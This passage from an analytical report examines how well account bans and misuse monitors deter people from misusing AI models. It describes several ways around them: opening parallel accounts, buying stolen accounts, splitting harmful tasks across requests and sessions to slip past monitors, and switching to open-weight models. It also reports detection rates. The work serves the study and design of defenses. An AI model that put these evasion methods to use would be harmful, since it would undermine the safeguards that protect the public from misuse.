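Blocking the answer as well as the account is most valuable when detection is already good. At a 5% detection rate, it raises the expected number of bans only from 10 to 10.5, but at 50% it doubles the number from 100 to 200.

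The beginner in the safety case could afford $5,000 but might not persist for another 200 days. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the delay, which is also the easiest part to avoid. Someone who opens 100 accounts at once at the start waits only two days for all of them. The table compares ways of replacing accounts when each request has a 50% chance of causing a ban.

| How the user replaces accounts | Accounts lost | Cost | Waiting time |
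|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | $5,000 | 200 days |
| All opened at the start | 100 | $5,000 | 2 days |
| Stolen accounts at $5, ready to use | 100 | $500 | none |
| Ten at a time, with the provider banning all ten together | 1,000 | $50,000 | 200 days |

The $5 price assumes a 90% discount, the largest that Kirk reported for resold AI access.

If the provider can recognise accounts that belong to the same user, one ban removes them all, and holding ten accounts becomes worse for the user than holding one. A provider may therefore gain more by linking accounts than by raising the price of each one. Stricter identity checks can help with both.

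Parallel accounts could also change the result of the safety case. Suppose bans account for 20 of the 60 days that safeguards added in the earlier example. If people use parallel accounts to avoid that wait, they need 80 days instead of 100. If 15% of them would persist for 80 days, the expected harm rises from $20 million to $30 million. The model now adds $20 million, which is over the threshold, although the provider is banning as many accounts as before.

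Bans also do little against someone who needs only a few answers. If each request carries a 5% chance of a ban, 86% of users who need three requests would finish on their first account. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

Another way to measure an attacker's effort is in money alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) starts from the price of each query and estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field. A provider could add the price of accounts lost to bans, but would still need to measure the delay separately.

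### Experiments on split tasks

The 5% and 50% are invented. The real chance of a ban depends on whether a monitor recognises the requests as harmful, which is hard when someone splits a harmful task into smaller requests, as GTG-1002 did.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much help a person can get this way. To get questions that weak models can't answer and well-protected models refuse, they had a model write harder and more harmful versions of questions from an existing test, then kept 50 biology questions, about 1% of those generated. The attacker was a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that did little better than guessing when it worked alone.

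GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. When a small model split each question into parts, asked GPT-5 about each part and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers came from guessing, and answering them correctly is much easier than building a working weapon. But the result shows that refusing direct questions gives much less protection than one would infer from the 1.3% score.

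The researchers then measured how well monitors could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that saw one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised its scores to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split tasks.

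Their alternative keeps each user's most suspicious requests from all sessions and judges them together. This raised the trained classifier's score on split tasks only from 0.76 to 0.79, while a larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A history is therefore of limited use unless the model can work out how the requests fit together.

False alarms remained common. In one test, 1 in 100 requests was harmful, and the monitors had to catch 90% of the harmful ones. Only 1.5% of flags were correct when the monitor assessed each request separately, compared with 13% when it used the history. The improvement would save reviewers a lot of work, but 13% is far too low for automatic bans.

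Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested three monitors on 336 cases in which a harmful task could be spread over separate sessions under one account. A monitor that judged each session alone caught only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96.2% of its flags were right. One that kept the most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, and 94.5% of its flags were right. The paper's own monitor lists the harmful capabilities a user has obtained and raises a flag when enough of them add up to a known type of attack. It caught 75.0%, so most of the gain over the single-session monitor came from keeping any history across sessions.

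These monitors look more accurate than Brown and Sabbaghi's partly because the test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases, unlike a real service's traffic. The study also covered only two kinds of harm, and the list-keeping monitor can recognise an attack only if an expert has already described its parts.

The catch rates give a rough idea of how many bans to expect. Suppose a task takes 200 requests, each with the same chance of a ban, and the provider bans everyone it catches. A monitor that catches 44.6% of such tasks would then produce an average of 0.6 bans per task, and one that catches 75% would produce 1.4. At $50 and two days per account, even with the better monitor the user would spend only about $70 and lose about three days. A monitor would have to catch 99.996% of tasks to produce the 10 bans in the earlier example.

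This estimate probably overstates how well the history-keeping monitors work. They are more likely to detect misuse as a user's record gets longer, and a new account has no record. If a banned user opens a new account that can't be linked to the old one, the first few requests are therefore less likely to be caught.

Catching more misuse within each session would help, because it doesn't depend on an old record. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as the model works. Before monitoring, outside testers had succeeded with 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. The monitor missed at least one success for only 16 of them. But the harmless sessions in the study were as long as 1.02 million tokens, and a monitor that checks throughout such a session has many chances to raise a false alarm.

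A monitor may also be able to act before a split task is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent often does something harmful, such as obtaining passwords, several requests before the final step. A ban at that point would leave the user's work unfinished, a greater loss than the price of the account.

### Monitors that compare accounts

Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps one account, the assumption a ban is most likely to break. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had AI agents solve difficult hacking exercises spread over several accounts, with each agent seeing only part of the work. At a modest rate of false alarms, a standard monitor caught about 20% of these attacks, but essentially all attacks that divided the work within one conversation.

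The monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. This slow step is rare, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and they counted a refusal in a harmless conversation as a false alarm.

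| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Comparing accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Comparing accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helps, but it helps less as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the 1.47% rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them. The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard one, which may matter more than catching more of them, because the attacker obtains less before being banned.

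Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They used 1,159 user IDs and made more than 100,000 attacks. The monitor caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) that tried to mislead it. It also got better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because testers reused variations of the same attack even after switching IDs. This is encouraging for bans because a returning user may have habits that link the new account to the old one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues still conclude that a persistent attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

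Similar requests are weaker evidence that accounts are linked than a shared payment card or identity document is. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines groups of people or accounts that share answers where the provider can't see them, and so may look like several independent users. Stronger identity checks make the two easier to tell apart, but they reduce privacy and make access harder for some honest users, such as those without a passport. A provider should consider these effects when deciding how much to delay misusers.

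### Open-weight models as a substitute

Even a ban that no one can evade applies only to the provider's own service. A banned user can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals with some further training and run it without an account. On this view, bans mainly inconvenience people until they switch models.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated their experiment with attackers that used stronger open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions both by itself and with help from GPT-5, so losing access to GPT-5 would not have lowered that attacker's score on this test. Help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 percentage points, so the result depended on which protected model the attacker could reach.

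Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a more recent case on its page *Open-weight models*, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the developers had delivered the fixes to users. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented this. The defense has to come from browser makers, who can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

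The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds a gap of four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, though it covers an earlier set of models.

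A ban still has some effect if the substitute is slower or weaker. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a definition of uplift that includes help in reaching an outcome faster or more reliably, as well as help in reaching one that was otherwise impossible. By that definition, a user who has to wait four months for an equally capable open-weight model has lost some uplift. Defenders can use those months to find and fix the weaknesses that the new model can exploit. Closed models have also usually improved by the time the open-weight model arrives. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up".

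A provider's service can also be worth having when an open-weight model is just as good, because the provider can run its model faster. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of someone whose own computer produces one token a second, while the provider's machines produce 100. That person could rent faster machines, but the rental company can close accounts too.

The reply is convincing for abilities that only the newest closed models have, but much weaker for phishing emails, ordinary malware and anything else that open-weight models already do well. The gap also limits how much delay a ban can usefully cause. Someone facing 200 days of replacing accounts could instead wait about 120 days for an open-weight model that roughly matches today's closed models, so any delay beyond about four months adds little.

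Open-weight models also complicate the safety case's threshold, because Clymer and colleagues count only the harm that a provider's model adds to what would happen without it. Suppose better open-weight models raise the harm people could cause without the provider's model from $10 million to $18 million a year, while total harm with the provider's protected model stays at $20 million. The model's contribution falls from $10 million to $2 million, so the provider could weaken its bans and still stay under the $15 million threshold. A provider that publishes such a calculation should therefore report total harm as well as its model's contribution.
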